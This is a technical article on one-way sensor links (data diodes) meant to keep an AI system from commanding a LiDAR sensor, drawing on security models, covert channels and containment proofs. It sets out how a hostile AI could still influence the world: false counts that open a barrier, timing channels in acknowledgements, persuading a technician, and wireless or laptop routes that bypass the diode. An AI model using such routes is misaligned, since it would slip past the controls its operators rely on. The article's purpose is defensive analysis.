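# One-way sensor interfaces that keep AI systems from sending commands through their sensors

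## What a one-way sensor interface is and what it is meant to prevent

A one-way sensor interface is a connection that carries measurements from a sensor to a computer and physically cannot carry anything back. Operators of power plants, railways and other critical machinery use such links to get readings out while keeping outsiders away from the controls. The same hardware can connect a sensor to a computer running an AI system, so that the AI can read the sensor but cannot send it commands. Nobody appears to have published a trial of this use with a LiDAR unit (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), so the case for it rests mostly on theory and on practice in neighbouring fields.

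### A LiDAR unit above a loading yard

Suppose a LiDAR unit on a mast overlooks a loading yard. A network cable connects it to a computer in the site office, where an AI system counts vehicles arriving, waiting and leaving. The mast end of the cable is the sensor side, and the office computer is the AI side.

The unit measures distance by emitting a short laser pulse and timing its reflection, which is picked up by a detector next to the laser. Since the light travels out and back, the distance is d = c × t / 2, where c is the speed of light (about 300,000 kilometres per second) and t is the delay. The reflection from a lorry 60 metres away arrives after about 400 nanoseconds, and a timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by about 15 centimetres.

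A distance alone does not locate anything, so the unit also records the direction of each pulse as a horizontal angle α and a vertical angle ω. Those three numbers give a point in space:

x = d cos ω cos α, y = d cos ω sin α, z = d sin ω

The sensor sweeps thousands of pulses a second across the yard, producing thousands of such points, which together form a point cloud. The tarmac appears as a flat sheet of points, and a lorry appears as a box-shaped cluster on the sheet. The AI system counts the clusters.

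Counting only requires data to flow down the mast, but the cable carries data both ways. An ordinary network port contains a transmitter and a receiver. Manufacturers use the receiver so that people can give the unit a network address, choose where it sends its point cloud, adjust how it scans and install new firmware (the software built into the device). The unit therefore accepts messages through the same connector it uses to send the point cloud, though which messages it accepts varies by model.

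A command path is any route by which data from the AI side can change the sensor's settings, firmware or behaviour. In the yard, the cable is a command path from the day the installer plugs it in, although nobody designed it as an output for the AI system. It connects to a device with a laser and, in many models, a motor. The harm from a hostile change of settings depends on what else relies on the sensor. It would only spoil the vehicle count if that is all the LiDAR unit feeds, but it could get someone killed if the unit also triggers the emergency stop on a crane.

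### Firewalls, data diodes, gateways and air gaps

Most sites would close the command path with a firewall. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a firewall as a device or program that controls the flow of traffic between networks or hosts with differing security postures. In the yard, it would sit on the cable, allowing point-cloud packets through to the office and blocking all traffic towards the mast.

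An "outbound only" firewall rule restricts who can open a connection, but it can still let replies reach the sensor. Many firewalls use stateful filtering, which means they keep track of connections. Once a rule lets the sensor open a connection to the office, the firewall also lets the office's replies through without a separate rule. *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, guidance that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) released with partners including its Australian counterpart, ASD's ACSC (2026), lists this among the technique's advantages, and on an ordinary network it is one. (Operational technology means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment.) But if a LiDAR unit already contains malicious firmware, a reply is enough to deliver instructions to it.

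The operator can write a stricter rule that drops the replies too, or buy a firewall that reads each packet and blocks commands while passing requests for data. Either way, the protection depends on settings in a machine that can physically pass traffic in both directions. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes firewalls as very flexible and treats correct configuration as essential. That flexibility is a problem here because an administrator can change the rule by mistake, or an intruder who gains administrator access can change it deliberately. An intruder who finds a flaw in the firewall's software may not need to change the rule at all. NCSC notes that devices at the edge of a network are especially exposed to attack when they have known vulnerabilities. It recommends updating them by default and replacing them before the manufacturer stops supporting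 them, which is easy to forget when the firewall is halfway down a mast.

NIST's online glossary, in its *Data Diode* entry, defines a data diode as an appliance or device that allows data to travel only one way. In a common design, a single optical fibre joins a light source on the sensor side to a light detector on the AI side. The AI side has no light source and the sensor side has no detector. Even an intruder with complete control of the receiving computer cannot send anything back through the diode, because no component at that end can put a signal on the fibre. The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, an industry body for the security of automated plants, notes that a diode, unlike a firewall, cannot be reprogrammed to allow two-way flow. NCSC emphasises that accidentally misconfiguring the device or the network around it cannot restore two-way communication either. However, someone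 could still restore it by running a cable around the diode.

Plain diodes are hard to use with much ordinary network software because it relies on replies. Under TCP, the protocol behind most file transfers and web pages, the receiver has to acknowledge the data it gets. If no acknowledgement arrives, the sender resends the data and eventually stops trying. A unidirectional gateway works around this with software at each end of the diode. The program on the sensor side supplies the acknowledgements and pushes the bare data across, and the program on the AI side presents that data as though it were the sensor. NIST's glossary describes a *unidirectional gateway* as a combination of hardware that is physically unable to send anything back to the source network and software that replicates databases and emulates protocol servers and devices, but it also lists the term as another name for a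 data diode. The distinction matters because only the hardware makes the link one-way, so a bug in the gateway's software can lose or garble the point cloud but cannot open a route back to the sensor.

An air gap is an older and cruder measure than a diode. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, defines it as an interface between two systems that have no physical connection and exchange data only manually, under human control. His example is a person carrying a disk across a room. In the yard, someone would have to collect a disk from the mast every so often, and a vehicle count that arrives hours late is of little use to a dispatcher. An air gap also doesn't limit data to one direction, because the person who carries the disk down can carry it back up with new files for the sensor side. A diode provides a continuous feed in a fixed direction, but without a human check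 on each transfer.

### What a diode does and does not establish

Once a diode is on the cable, it is tempting to say that the AI system "can't touch anything". That sentence runs together three separate claims:

- The AI side cannot send anything to the sensor over this link.
- The sensor contains nothing that an outside signal could drive.
- The AI system has no other way to act on the world.

A diode only stops the AI side from sending over the link. NCSC says that a diode "solely ensures data directionality". The other two claims may be true of a particular yard, but somebody has to check them separately.

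Whether an outside signal could drive the sensor depends on its reception paths, meaning every part of the device that can take in a signal, whether by wire, radio, light or sound. Many devices have more of these than the one connector the installer thinks about. The mast may have a wireless adapter so that technicians need not climb it, and there may be a second socket for maintenance, neither of which runs through the diode. NCSC points out that a wireless network extends beyond the site boundary, so physical barriers cannot be relied on to protect it. The LiDAR unit also takes in light without it passing through the diode, and this path cannot be removed because the sensor needs light to work.

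Maintenance seems the easiest route to overlook. With the diode in place, nobody can adjust the LiDAR unit from the office, so a technician has to plug in a laptop on the sensor side. If that laptop was previously connected to the office network, anything it picked up there bypasses the diode. NCSC uses an infected laptop joined to a production network as its example of contamination, and says operators should trust the device they administer from at least as much as the system they administer. For the yard, that probably means using a laptop that never connects to the AI side.

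The claim that the AI system has no other way to act depends on how the office is set up, not on the mast. If the yard's barrier opens when the count falls below twenty, the AI system can open it by reporting nineteen, without sending a single packet to the LiDAR unit. If a dispatcher reads the count off a screen and uses it to direct lorries, the AI system acts through the dispatcher. The same computer may also have an internet connection. Each of these is an actuation path, a route by which a signal leads to a physical effect, and even a perfect diode on the sensor cable blocks none of them. Under a separate NCSC principle, monitoring, analytics and business systems should observe and analyse but have no direct control over operational equipment. An operator who wants to apply this to the AI system has to do so for each connection.

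The diode is still useful because it stops commands from travelling back through one cable without relying on anyone's software. With that path blocked, an engineer can spend the remaining effort on the barrier, the screen and the laptop.

### Two directions of use

Diodes serve two purposes that call for opposite orientations.

Governments and armed forces use data diodes for confidentiality, to keep secrets in. The diode lets data flow only into the secret network. Weather reports, software updates or intercepted messages can enter, but no document can leave by the same route, even if a spy controls a machine inside. The security manual of New Zealand's Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB) refers to this use when it describes diodes on one-way gateways as protecting the higher classified system.

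Industrial operators mostly want integrity, which means keeping a system's behaviour free from outside interference. For this purpose, the diode lets data leave the protected system but not enter it. A dam operator, for example, may be willing to let anyone see how much water is passing the floodgates, provided that outsiders cannot move them. MITRE's *Directional Network Link*, an entry in a catalogue of defensive techniques kept by a US non-profit, describes a safety system whose information others can view without being able to modify or interfere with it. In factories, engineers commonly sort networks into numbered levels, with the physical equipment at the bottom and the business systems at the top. According to NIST, a one-way gateway between levels 2 and 3 may protect level 2 and below from an attack that starts higher up.

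The loading yard is an integrity case. The LiDAR unit is the protected system, the AI system is the outside party, and the diode points from the mast to the office. The point cloud need not be secret from the AI, since the whole purpose is for the AI to read it. Seen from the office, though, the same diode points inwards, so it also prevents the AI's computer from leaking files up the mast. The yard gets a little confidentiality for nothing, on that one cable. (Formal security models treat the two properties as mirror images.)

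The diode's direction also determines which side must handle untrusted data. When a diode brings outside material into a secret network, software on the protected side must read it, and a malformed file can exploit a bug in that software. NCSC therefore does not regard a diode followed by software checks as a full solution for moving data between networks with different levels of trust. At a minimum, it expects hardware to verify the structure of the content. The LiDAR unit in the yard avoids this problem because it receives no data over the link. The office computer is still exposed, since anyone who can tamper with the sensor side can send it false or malformed points.

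A site manager who wants to change settings from a desk again may propose a second diode, pointing up the mast. This would undo the protection of the first, because the two one-way devices together would form a two-way connection that could carry commands. NCSC describes a diode in each direction, with software on the trusted side managing the exchange, as an anti-pattern (a known bad design that people keep reinventing).

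### The threat the design assumes

A firewall may be enough for a yard whose owner worries about careless staff or an untargeted computer virus. The argument for a diode assumes a much stronger opponent. NCSC's descriptions of one-way traffic range from a protocol that needs no replies, combined with network rules, to hardware for high-threat or high-risk environments.

The assumption is that the AI system, or an intruder who controls its computer, may send anything on the link, including malformed packets, at any speed and for any length of time. It may know every administrator's password and every command in the LiDAR manual. It may have replaced the office computer's operating system and the firmware of its network card. Under this assumption, a firewall that staff manage from the office network is already compromised, and so is a password for the LiDAR unit's settings page if anyone has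 ever typed it on the AI side.

The diode blocks packets sent toward the sensor for the same physical reason whether they come from an AI system pursuing its own aim, a faulty program or a criminal in another country. Nobody has to work out the AI system's aims to decide whether the sensor is safe from it over that cable. The link also stays one-way if the sensor side is compromised too. Malicious firmware on the mast can send any data down to the office, but it can't receive a reply over that link.

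The assumption is that the opponent can do anything to the office computer that software can do, but that nobody opens the diode's case, swaps its parts or runs a wire past it. Locks and inspections have to prevent that physical tampering. NCSC suggests that a site under attack may be able to cut its other connections and leave a diode feed running, perhaps with extra checks that the incoming values fall within the expected range. A yard manager who suspects the AI computer could disconnect it from every other network, keep sending it the point cloud and monitor the count.

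## What formal models prove about one-way data flow

A manager who keeps sending the point cloud to a suspect AI computer is relying on the claim that nothing the AI side does can change the sensor. Computer scientists developed ways to state such claims precisely and prove them in the 1970s and early 1980s, mostly for military computers shared by people with different clearances. These methods settle whether the AI side can affect the sensor through the cable, but they settle much less about its influence through the yard, because the AI system's reports can change what happens there and therefore what the sensor measures.

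### Rules about reading and writing

The oldest approach is a pair of rules for keeping secrets. Bell and LaPadula's *Secure Computer Systems* (1973) described a computer system in general mathematical terms and defined security and compromise exactly. Their later reports separated reading from writing. The finished model gives a secrecy level to every subject (a person or program that acts) and every object (a file or other store of data). A subject may read only objects at or below its own level and write only to objects at or above it. The writing rule stops a program that handles top-secret files from copying them into a public one. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) restates the two rules and points out that together they let information move only upward, even when some of the programs are untrustworthy.

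To use these rules in the loading yard, the operator would rank the office computer above the mast. The AI system could then read the point cloud but could not write anything that the LiDAR unit reads.

MITRE's report is better known for reversing these rules. Kenneth Biba, who wrote it, was concerned with whether information was valid rather than who saw it. His strict integrity policy, now usually called the Biba rule, assigns an integrity level to each subject and object. A subject may read only from its own level or above and write only to its own level or below. An untrusted program can therefore read a trusted table but not alter it, and a trusted program cannot take input from an untrusted one. Under this policy, the yard's LiDAR unit ranks above the AI system, and the permitted flow again runs from the mast to the office. The same diode satisfies both rules if the operator ranks the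 two sides in opposite orders.

Biba defined a subsystem as having integrity if people can trust it to follow a well-defined code of behaviour, whether that code is good or bad. By this definition, a LiDAR unit that has always measured distances two centimetres too short keeps its integrity until someone changes that error.

Biba also classified threats by where they come from and whether they act directly or indirectly. A stranger with a knife is an external, direct threat, and poison in the food is an external, indirect one. In the yard, a packet that slows the scanner is a direct threat, and a doctored firmware file that a technician installs in good faith is an indirect one. A diode stops the packet but not the file. It also does nothing about faults that were in the firmware from the start. Biba left those to program verification.

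Rules like these need a component to enforce them. MITRE describes one called a *reference monitor*, which must check every access, resist tampering and provably follow the policy. A diode meets the last two requirements well because it has so few parts. It meets the first only if no other connection bypasses it, and a single wireless adapter on the mast would do so.

### Lampson's confinement problem

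*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) examines routes that access rules miss because the designer did not think of them. In its example, a customer runs a stranger's program on private data and wants to be sure that it passes none of the data to the program's owner. Blocking the program's files and messages is not enough, because the program could encode data in the bill for its services, which the owner has to see. Lampson thought that a restricted form of bill would still carry a few bits or tens of bits. The program could also vary its load on the computer, so that another program could read the signal in the machine's speed.

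The bill is a *legitimate channel* because it is meant to carry information. The changes in speed are a *covert channel* because nobody intended them to carry any. Lampson noted that even a noisy, slow covert channel can carry a message reliably with a suitable code, as long as the effect is not zero.

One of his examples requires only permission to read. Many systems lock a file while a program has it open, so that nobody else can write to it. A confined program can send a string of ones and zeros, without writing anything, by opening and closing the file in a pattern. A partner outside receives them by repeatedly trying to write to the file and noting when the attempt fails.

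In the yard, the AI system is the untrusted program, and the LiDAR unit is the component that must receive nothing from it. The vehicle count resembles the bill, because each number from 0 to 63 carries six bits to the dispatcher whether or not it is the true count.

Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation, which forbids a confined program from calling any other program. He called this quite impractical on a shared computer, where even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. It is practical on a single sensor cable because a program that counts lorries never needs to call the sensor. Where isolation is impractical, a designer would have to list every channel that could leak information and block each one. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in even a moderately complex system.

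### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) treats a system as a machine with an internal state that users change by issuing commands. It calls one group of users *noninterfering* with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

To make that exact, let w be any sequence of commands from all the users, and let w − G be the same sequence with every command from group G struck out. Let view(u, w) be what user u sees after the machine has carried out w. Group G does not interfere with group H if

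view(u, w) = view(u, w − G) for every sequence w and every user u in H

In the yard example, a complete log of a day's inputs could be replayed with everything the AI side sent removed. The AI side does not interfere with the LiDAR unit if the unit receives the same data in the replay as in the original run, and if this holds for every possible log.

This is hard to establish by testing because it must hold for every possible log. A single 1,500-byte packet can have 2 to the power of 12,000 different contents, which is too many to try on a firewall. A diode makes those tests unnecessary because none of the packets reaches the mast. Goguen and Meseguer call a group "invisible" when it can see the others without being seen, and an AI system behind a diode is invisible to the sensor in this sense.

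Their definition covers only what users learn through the machine. They note that users can presumably get information in other ways, outside the system, but they do not attempt to describe those. This is a large omission for a sensor, which constantly measures the outside world.

### The sensor equation, with and without the yard

Let S(t) be the state of the sensor side at step t, including its settings, its firmware and its latest measurements. Let E(t) be the state of the environment, meaning the lorries, the weather and anyone on the mast. Let A(t) be the AI system's output. On an ordinary two-way cable, the sensor's next state can depend on all three:

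S(t+1) = f(S(t), E(t), A(t))

A diode removes the last term:

S(t+1) = f(S(t), E(t))

The AI system still reads the sensor, so its output depends on past sensor data:

A(t) = g(S(0), S(1), …, S(t))

With the sensor's starting state and the whole course of the environment fixed, S(1) = f(S(0), E(0)) does not depend on A. S(2) = f(S(1), E(1)) does not depend on A either, because S(1) does not, and the same reasoning applies to every later time. The sensor therefore goes through exactly the same states if g is replaced with any other program, however capable or hostile. This property is called noninterference. The proof uses no information about the AI system.

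S and A will still change together, because the AI system computes A from S. An observer who saw the point cloud and the count rise at the same moment could not tell from this alone which caused the other to rise. McLean's *Security Models and Information Flow* draws a related distinction between theories of information flow and theories that only describe information sharing. The sensor and the AI share information about the yard, but influence across the diode runs only from the sensor to the AI.

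The weak point is the assumption of a fixed environment. In a working yard, people and machines act on the AI system's reports, so the environment's next state depends on them:

E(t+1) = k(E(t), A(t))

Putting this into the sensor equation gives

S(t+2) = f(S(t+1), k(E(t), A(t)))

The AI system's output now appears in the sensor's state two steps later, even though the diode works perfectly. Suppose twenty lorries are inside and another is waiting at the barrier, which opens when the reported count falls below twenty. If the AI system correctly reports twenty, the barrier stays shut and the next sweep shows twenty clusters, but if it reports nineteen, the waiting lorry enters and the sweep shows twenty-one. By choosing which count to report, the AI system sends the sensor one bit through the lorry's movement.

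How much this matters depends on which part of the sensor's state the environment can change. The state includes the measurements, M, and the configuration, C, which covers the scan rate, network address and firmware. An extra lorry changes M. If the configuration changes only on command and no command arrives, then C(t+1) = C(t) regardless of the traffic, so the AI system can affect what the sensor measures but not how it works.

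That separation can fail. Some units may adjust themselves to the scene. Malicious firmware could read the coming and going of lorries as a code, although at one bit a minute a 32-bit command would take 32 minutes. A technician is also part of the environment and seems the more likely problem. If the AI system reports that the sensor is drifting, and the technician reinstalls the firmware because of that report, A has changed C through the technician.

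The noninterference approach can include that person. Goguen and Meseguer meant it to apply to systems with manual parts, and they did not assume that interference passes automatically along a chain. A policy could let the AI system influence the dispatcher, and the dispatcher influence the yard, while forbidding direct influence from the AI system on the sensor. The usual mathematics for such policies comes from John Rushby's widely cited 1992 SRI report, *Noninterference, transitivity, and channel-control security policies*. His test removes only the AI side's actions that no approved intermediary could have passed on, rather than all of them. A proof of this kind would show that the AI system influences the sensor only through the dispatcher, but not that the dispatcher notices a false count.

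### What one acknowledgement can carry

Engineers sometimes propose an almost one-way link, in which the point cloud goes down to the office and only a brief acknowledgement comes back for each packet. The receiver's choice of whether to send an acknowledgement carries information, even though the acknowledgement contains no command.

Suppose the mast sends 1,000 packets a second and the AI side can send or withhold an acknowledgement for each. Each choice carries one bit, so up to 1,000 bits a second can flow back. At that rate, a 32-bit command takes 32 milliseconds to send, and a one-megabyte firmware file (eight million bits) takes a little over two hours.

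The receiver can send more information by varying when it replies. If the sender can distinguish eight different delays, each acknowledgement carries three bits instead of one. An ordinary TCP acknowledgement can carry even more, because it includes a 16-bit number for how much more data the receiver can take, and a dishonest receiver could put a message there.

An uncompromised LiDAR unit would not decode the pattern in the acknowledgements and would only resend the data. The channel works only if something on the mast, such as malicious firmware, records and decodes the pattern. A diode stops the AI side from signalling even a compromised sensor, but a link with acknowledgements does not.

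Biba had covered the general case in the MITRE report. He treated a request from one program to another as a write, because it changes what the receiving program does next. He generally required that the requesting program not learn whether its request had succeeded. If it needs an answer, the answer counts as a second request in the opposite direction, and each program must have permission to call the other. A link with acknowledgements of any length fails this test.

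In the 1990s, the US Naval Research Laboratory developed a compromise called the NRL Pump. It was designed to send messages reliably from a less secret system to a more secret one, where the receiver might try to leak secrets through the timing of its acknowledgements. The Pump stores each message in a buffer and sends the acknowledgement itself, so the receiver's own acknowledgement never reaches the sender. It delays each reply by a random amount and keeps the average delay close to the receiver's recent average, because the buffer would fill up if the Pump replied at full speed while the receiver was slow. The receiver can still signal by speeding up or slowing down over many messages, but the random delays add noise to the signal, and an analyst can calculate an upper limit on the rate of the leak.

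This follows Lampson's earlier suggestion that customers who could accept some leakage might limit a covert channel's capacity instead of closing it. Limiting capacity is better at protecting secrets than at blocking commands. At one bit a second, stealing a large database would take centuries, but sending a 32-bit command would take 32 seconds. If a short command sent through a sensor could be dangerous, a slow channel may be nearly as bad as a fast one.

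A true diode removes the channel because the receiver cannot reply, quickly or slowly. A unidirectional gateway's acknowledgements do not restore the channel, because they come from the sensor side and depend only on S and E. However, the sender never learns whether its data arrived, and the link must use protocols that work without acknowledgements.

### An AI terminal and the meaning of "remote"

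Srinivasan and Vasu (2026), in *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing*, apply similar reasoning to a complete AI terminal for places such as clinics. The terminal runs its AI model on its own hardware. It receives data over a one-way channel, such as a satellite broadcast, and sends out results as optical signals on its screen for a patient's phone to read. On the first page, they disclose a provisional patent application on parts of the design, so they probably have a financial interest in it.

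Data flow towards the AI, as in the yard, but the aim is different. Srinivasan and Vasu want to protect the terminal from outside attackers, whereas the yard's operator wants to protect the sensor from the AI. They still rely on the property that the yard needs, which is that the receiver does not transmit on the incoming channel during operation. They describe three levels of enforcement:

- The receiver has no circuitry that could transmit on that channel, as with a receive-only satellite terminal.
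- A certified hardware data diode blocks the return direction at the boundary.
- Software policy blocks outgoing traffic, although the terminal keeps an ordinary two-way network port.

They rate the two hardware levels as unconditional and the software level as conditional on correct operation. They prove that no program running on a receive-only terminal can transmit on the incoming channel, because software cannot create missing hardware. This theorem also applies, with little change, to the AI side of the yard's diode.

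In their main theorem, which is much broader, Srinivasan and Vasu prove that the terminal's "remote attack surface", the set of interfaces a remote attacker can reach, is empty. The proof labels each interface as needing physical presence or nearby radio equipment, so none is labelled "remote". This result depends on their definition of a remote attacker as one who works through conventional networks. They accept that someone with a strong transmitter could inject a radio signal from a significant distance, but they class that person as "physical". An attacker who beams a signal at the antenna from many kilometres away therefore doesn't count as remote. The theorem follows almost immediately from that definition, and it gives little information about how far away a real attacker has to be.

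The design's security also depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that nobody compromised the hardware or firmware before delivery, which Srinivasan and Vasu call the unexamined assumption the design relies on most. The second is that the terminal checks a cryptographic signature on all incoming data before processing it. An intruder who steals the signing key could send malicious firmware to every terminal in range, which Srinivasan and Vasu class as a supply-chain threat rather than a remote one. Yet in their maintenance scheme, staff at an operations centre send restart and firmware commands to terminals by broadcast. Most people would call that remote access, even though the terminal cannot reply.

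The argument applies least well to the software level, where the terminal keeps a standard network port and receives ordinary network traffic. The model's remote attacker may inject traffic on any network path. Blocking outgoing packets does not keep incoming ones out, so only the signature check protects the terminal. Srinivasan and Vasu nevertheless extend their conclusions to this level, including a proof that no network worm can reach the terminal, even though that proof requires a terminal with no network interface.

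The patient's phone also completes a loop like the one in the yard. It reads the AI's output from the screen and has its own network connection, so the output can reach the outside world even if the channel into the terminal is one-way.

### Proofs about software that acts for an AI

The other paths out of the yard's office computer need a different kind of guarantee, because a barrier there has to accept some commands to be useful. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) try to provide one for agentic frameworks, the software that turns an AI model's output into actions such as opening a file. They ask what such a framework will allow, regardless of what the model requests.

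The method represents the AI as an empty procedure that can return any action on a fixed list. A proof checker must then confirm that the framework obeys its safety policy for every possible sequence of those actions. This is like replacing g with an arbitrary program in the sensor equation. In both cases, the result does not depend on the AI's abilities or motives.

The proof has two parts. The first shows that a simplified model of the framework satisfies the policy for every sequence of actions. The second shows that each step of the detailed model matches a permitted step in the simplified one. Together, these imply that the detailed model satisfies the policy too. Moon and Varshney completed this proof for PocketFlow, a very small framework, using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The AI could choose among four kinds of action. The policy confined file reading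 to one folder, limited tools to an approved list and capped the number of steps.

The guarantee for the running system depends on a condition called effect exclusivity: every effect that the AI can have on the outside world must pass through the framework. This is the software equivalent of having no cable that bypasses the diode. The proof does not cover operating system bugs, hardware faults, or timing and side channels. It also does not cover whether the AI's reports are true. A verified framework could restrict the yard's AI to reporting a whole number from 0 to 99, but the AI could still report 19 lorries when there are 20.

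The policy can also fail to express the intended requirement. Moon and Varshney used language models to write the formal specifications. In one comparison, a language model that could see the program's code left blank a field that the safety rule was about. This made the rule trivially true, and the specification passed the proof checker and all three of their quality tests. They say an extra check is needed to catch this.

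Such a proof guarantees little about a framework that gives the AI a general command shell, because the shell can do almost anything. The guarantee gets stronger as the list of actions gets shorter. A diode is the extreme case, since the AI side has no actions on that cable. Verified software is more useful at the barrier, where it could prevent more than one opening every five minutes, whatever count arrives. That would limit how much k in the environment equation depends on A.

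### When the connections change

All of these proofs assume that the connections stay as the model describes them. *Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) examines what an inspector misses when the connections change. It distinguishes an *instantaneous cut*, the number of links that cross a boundary at one moment, from a *temporal cut*, the number of different links that cross it at any time during a period.

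A network of four computers shows the difference. Computers 0 and 1 are on one side of a boundary, and 2 and 3 are on the other. At even steps, the live links are 0–1 and 2–3. At odd steps, they are 0–2 and 1–3. An inspector who checks at an even step finds no live link crossing the boundary, but a message can go from 0 to 1 at that step and from 1 to 3 at the next. In Takashita's simulated network of 16,384 computers, at 93% of steps no link crossed the boundary, but permanently separating the two halves would have meant blocking 8,192 links.

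If P links always cross the boundary and R more cross it at only one step in every T, an inspection at a random step misses the R links with probability (T − 1)/T. In the yard, the diode makes P zero. If a technician connects a laptop to the LiDAR unit for one hour every 30 days, R is 1 and T is 720 hours, so someone who checks the mast at a random hour has a 99.86% chance of finding no path towards the sensor.

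Takashita interprets air gaps the same way. The Stuxnet malware crossed one on removable media, and a check for network cables would not have covered the moment it crossed. The operator has an advantage here in deciding when each transfer happens and being able to inspect it then. But in the simulation, a defender who knew the schedule and ran one step late contained nothing. Scanning the laptop a week before the visit is a similar mistake if the laptop goes back on the office network in between.

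These results are exact for a known schedule of links, but on a real site somebody has to find the links first. Takashita tested a tool for this on a trading program, using a written map of what each part of the program was allowed to reach. The tool traced the paths through the code and found all eight planted holes, while the program's existing search for forbidden words found two. The test was small, and Takashita ran it on their own software.

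The tool did worse on a second program, at first reporting three entry points that could reach a dangerous function when there were eleven. It had not followed one type of internal message or recognised an alternative way of naming a software module. Takashita fixed both faults in an afternoon, but the trading program had never exposed them.

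## How one-way links are built and how they perform in tests

A data diode is usually an ordinary two-way link with a part left out, such as a single wire or the whole transmitter at one end. Which part is left out determines how easily someone could later restore two-way communication. Most of the remaining work is in software, because network equipment and programs expect replies at almost every stage.

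### The optical diode, part by part

In a fibre-optic link, a transmitter at one end uses a laser or a light-emitting diode (LED) to turn an electrical signal into light, and a receiver at the other end turns the light back into an electrical signal. According to the Fiber Optic Association's *Fiber Optic Transmitters and Receivers (Transceivers)*, most systems use a separate fibre for each direction, and most house the transmitter and receiver for each end in a single module, called a transceiver.

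An engineer could build a diode in the loading yard by putting one media converter (a small box that joins copper network cable to fibre) on the mast and another in the office. One fibre carries the point cloud from the mast's transmit port to the office's receive port. The engineer leaves out the usual return fibre, from the office's transmit port to the mast's receive port. In *An Implementation of an Optical Data Diode*, a report for Australia's defence research organisation, Stevens (1999) calls the absence of this fibre the essential part of the device.

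Stevens reduces the security argument to two facts an inspector can check: that no fibre joins the receiving side's transmitter to the sending side's receiver, and that nobody has replaced the receiving side's detector with a part that can also emit light.

Stevens rules out diodes built with transceivers that send and receive through the same optical port over a single fibre. If an engineer bought these by mistake, the link would look one-way because it has only one fibre, but data could travel in both directions.

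Some designs leave out other components as well as the return fibre. Arbit's *Data Diode* datasheet (2025) describes a receiving module with a light detector but no transmitter or firmware. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (Chan and Zhou, 2022) describes diodes with no transmitter on one side and no receiver on the other.

All of these are equally strong against an opponent who controls only the office computer's software, since software cannot plug in a fibre. They differ in how easily a technician could restore the return path by mistake. A technician who finds an empty transmit port and assumes that a cable has fallen out could reconnect it in minutes, whereas a receive-only module has no transmit port.

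### Keeping the sender's link alive

Network equipment checks for an incoming signal before it treats a link as connected, so leaving out the return fibre causes an immediate fault. Scott built a diode from shop-bought parts for *Tactical Data Diodes in Industrial Automation and Control Systems* (2015). When he unplugged the return fibre, the link light went dark and Windows listed the connection as disconnected. Menoher adds in a US patent, *Hardware-Enforced One-Way Information Flow Control Device* (2021), that network cards will not send without a valid link and that no software setting changes this.

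The mast's receive port therefore needs light from a source other than the office. Stevens and Scott each added a third converter solely to send a carrier signal into that port. This works, but the third converter's own network socket must stay empty, because a cable from it to the office network would let the office send packets to the mast.

An optical splitter avoids this problem by dividing the sender's light between two fibres. One goes to the office and the other loops back into the sender's receive port, so the mast can detect only its own signal. Menoher gets a similar result with two transceivers on the sending network card, each supplying the other's link signal.

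All these arrangements leave a working light detector on the sensor side, which the purest designs omit. Someone would have to go to the mast and move a fibre to exploit it.

### Other hardware, and "software diodes"

Diodes do not need a long fibre, or even light. The main designs differ in what blocks the return direction and in what it would take to restore it:

| Design | What prevents reverse flow | What would restore it |
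|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary fibre converters | No fibre leaves the receiving side's transmitter | Fitting a return fibre |
| Receive-only optical module | The receiving side has no light source | Swapping the module |
| Opto-isolator on a circuit board | An LED faces a detector, and nothing else joins the two halves | Rebuilding the board |
| Serial cable with a cut wire | No conductor runs in the return direction | Fitting an ordinary cable |
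| Send-only and receive-only network cards | Each card's circuitry lacks one direction | Swapping the cards |
| FPGA (a chip with reconfigurable circuits) | Only the one-way parts wired around the chip | A new chip configuration, if the wiring allows both directions |
| "Software diode" | Nothing physical | A changed rule or an exploitable bug |

An opto-isolator works like a fibre link but fits in a single component, in which an LED shines on a light detector. Sandia's *One-way network link keeps systems secure* describes an early use of the same principle. Curt Nilsen, a manager at the US laboratory, wanted to share unclassified arms-control monitoring data with people on classified and unclassified computers, so he sent it from an LED to a light detector.

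In *Ruggedized, compact and integrated one-way controlled interface to enforce confidentiality*, Mraz and Staubly (2016) put the whole diode on one circuit board. A strip with no electrical connections separates the sending half from the receiving half, and a single opto-isolator bridges it. A sealed board suits the intended users, soldiers and small vehicles, because there is no cable between the halves to cut or plug in wrongly. The patent claims a speed of at least 1 Mbit/s. At that minimum, the link would carry only about 10,400 LiDAR points a second, at 12 bytes each.

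Serial cables are simpler still. RS-232, an old standard for slow connections, uses a separate wire for each direction, so cutting one wire makes the cable one-way. Jones and Bowersox (2006), in *Secure Data Export and Auditing using Data Diodes*, chose it so that a person with very little knowledge of electronics could verify the device. They rejected USB and Ethernet because both need low-level exchanges in each direction, and fibre on the grounds that it is hard to tell which way data flow without taking the device apart.

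Stevens, by contrast, counts visual inspection as an advantage of his fibre design. Each view seems right for the device it describes, because an inspector can see that a fibre is missing between two open boxes but cannot see which way light travels inside a sealed one. The serial cable's weakness is that an ordinary cable may look much the same. Mraz and Staubly warn that designs relying on the cable need extra protection against incorrect configuration.

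Some one-way links use a send-only network card at one end and a receive-only card at the other, which builds the restriction into the circuitry at both ends. Mraz and Staubly describe a product of this kind by Owl Computing Technologies, which holds their patent. Menoher instead joins standard cards with a split fibre and plugs or omits the transmit port on the receiving card.

Menoher's patent claims speeds of at least 10 Gbit/s and says that tests have proven 100 and 400 Gbit/s. But in the patent's drawings, one label records a one-way test at 20 Gbit/s, and another records only that a 100-gigabit link was established. Even 10 Gbit/s would be ample for one LiDAR unit.

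An FPGA can process data quickly, but it does not make a link one-way by itself, because its logic is a configuration that somebody loads into it. A buyer should ask what sits between the sending and receiving circuits. If it is an opto-isolator or a single fibre, the direction is physical. If one chip has working connections in both directions, the protection is closer to that of a firewall. Menoher criticises custom FPGA devices as expensive, but was patenting an alternative to them.

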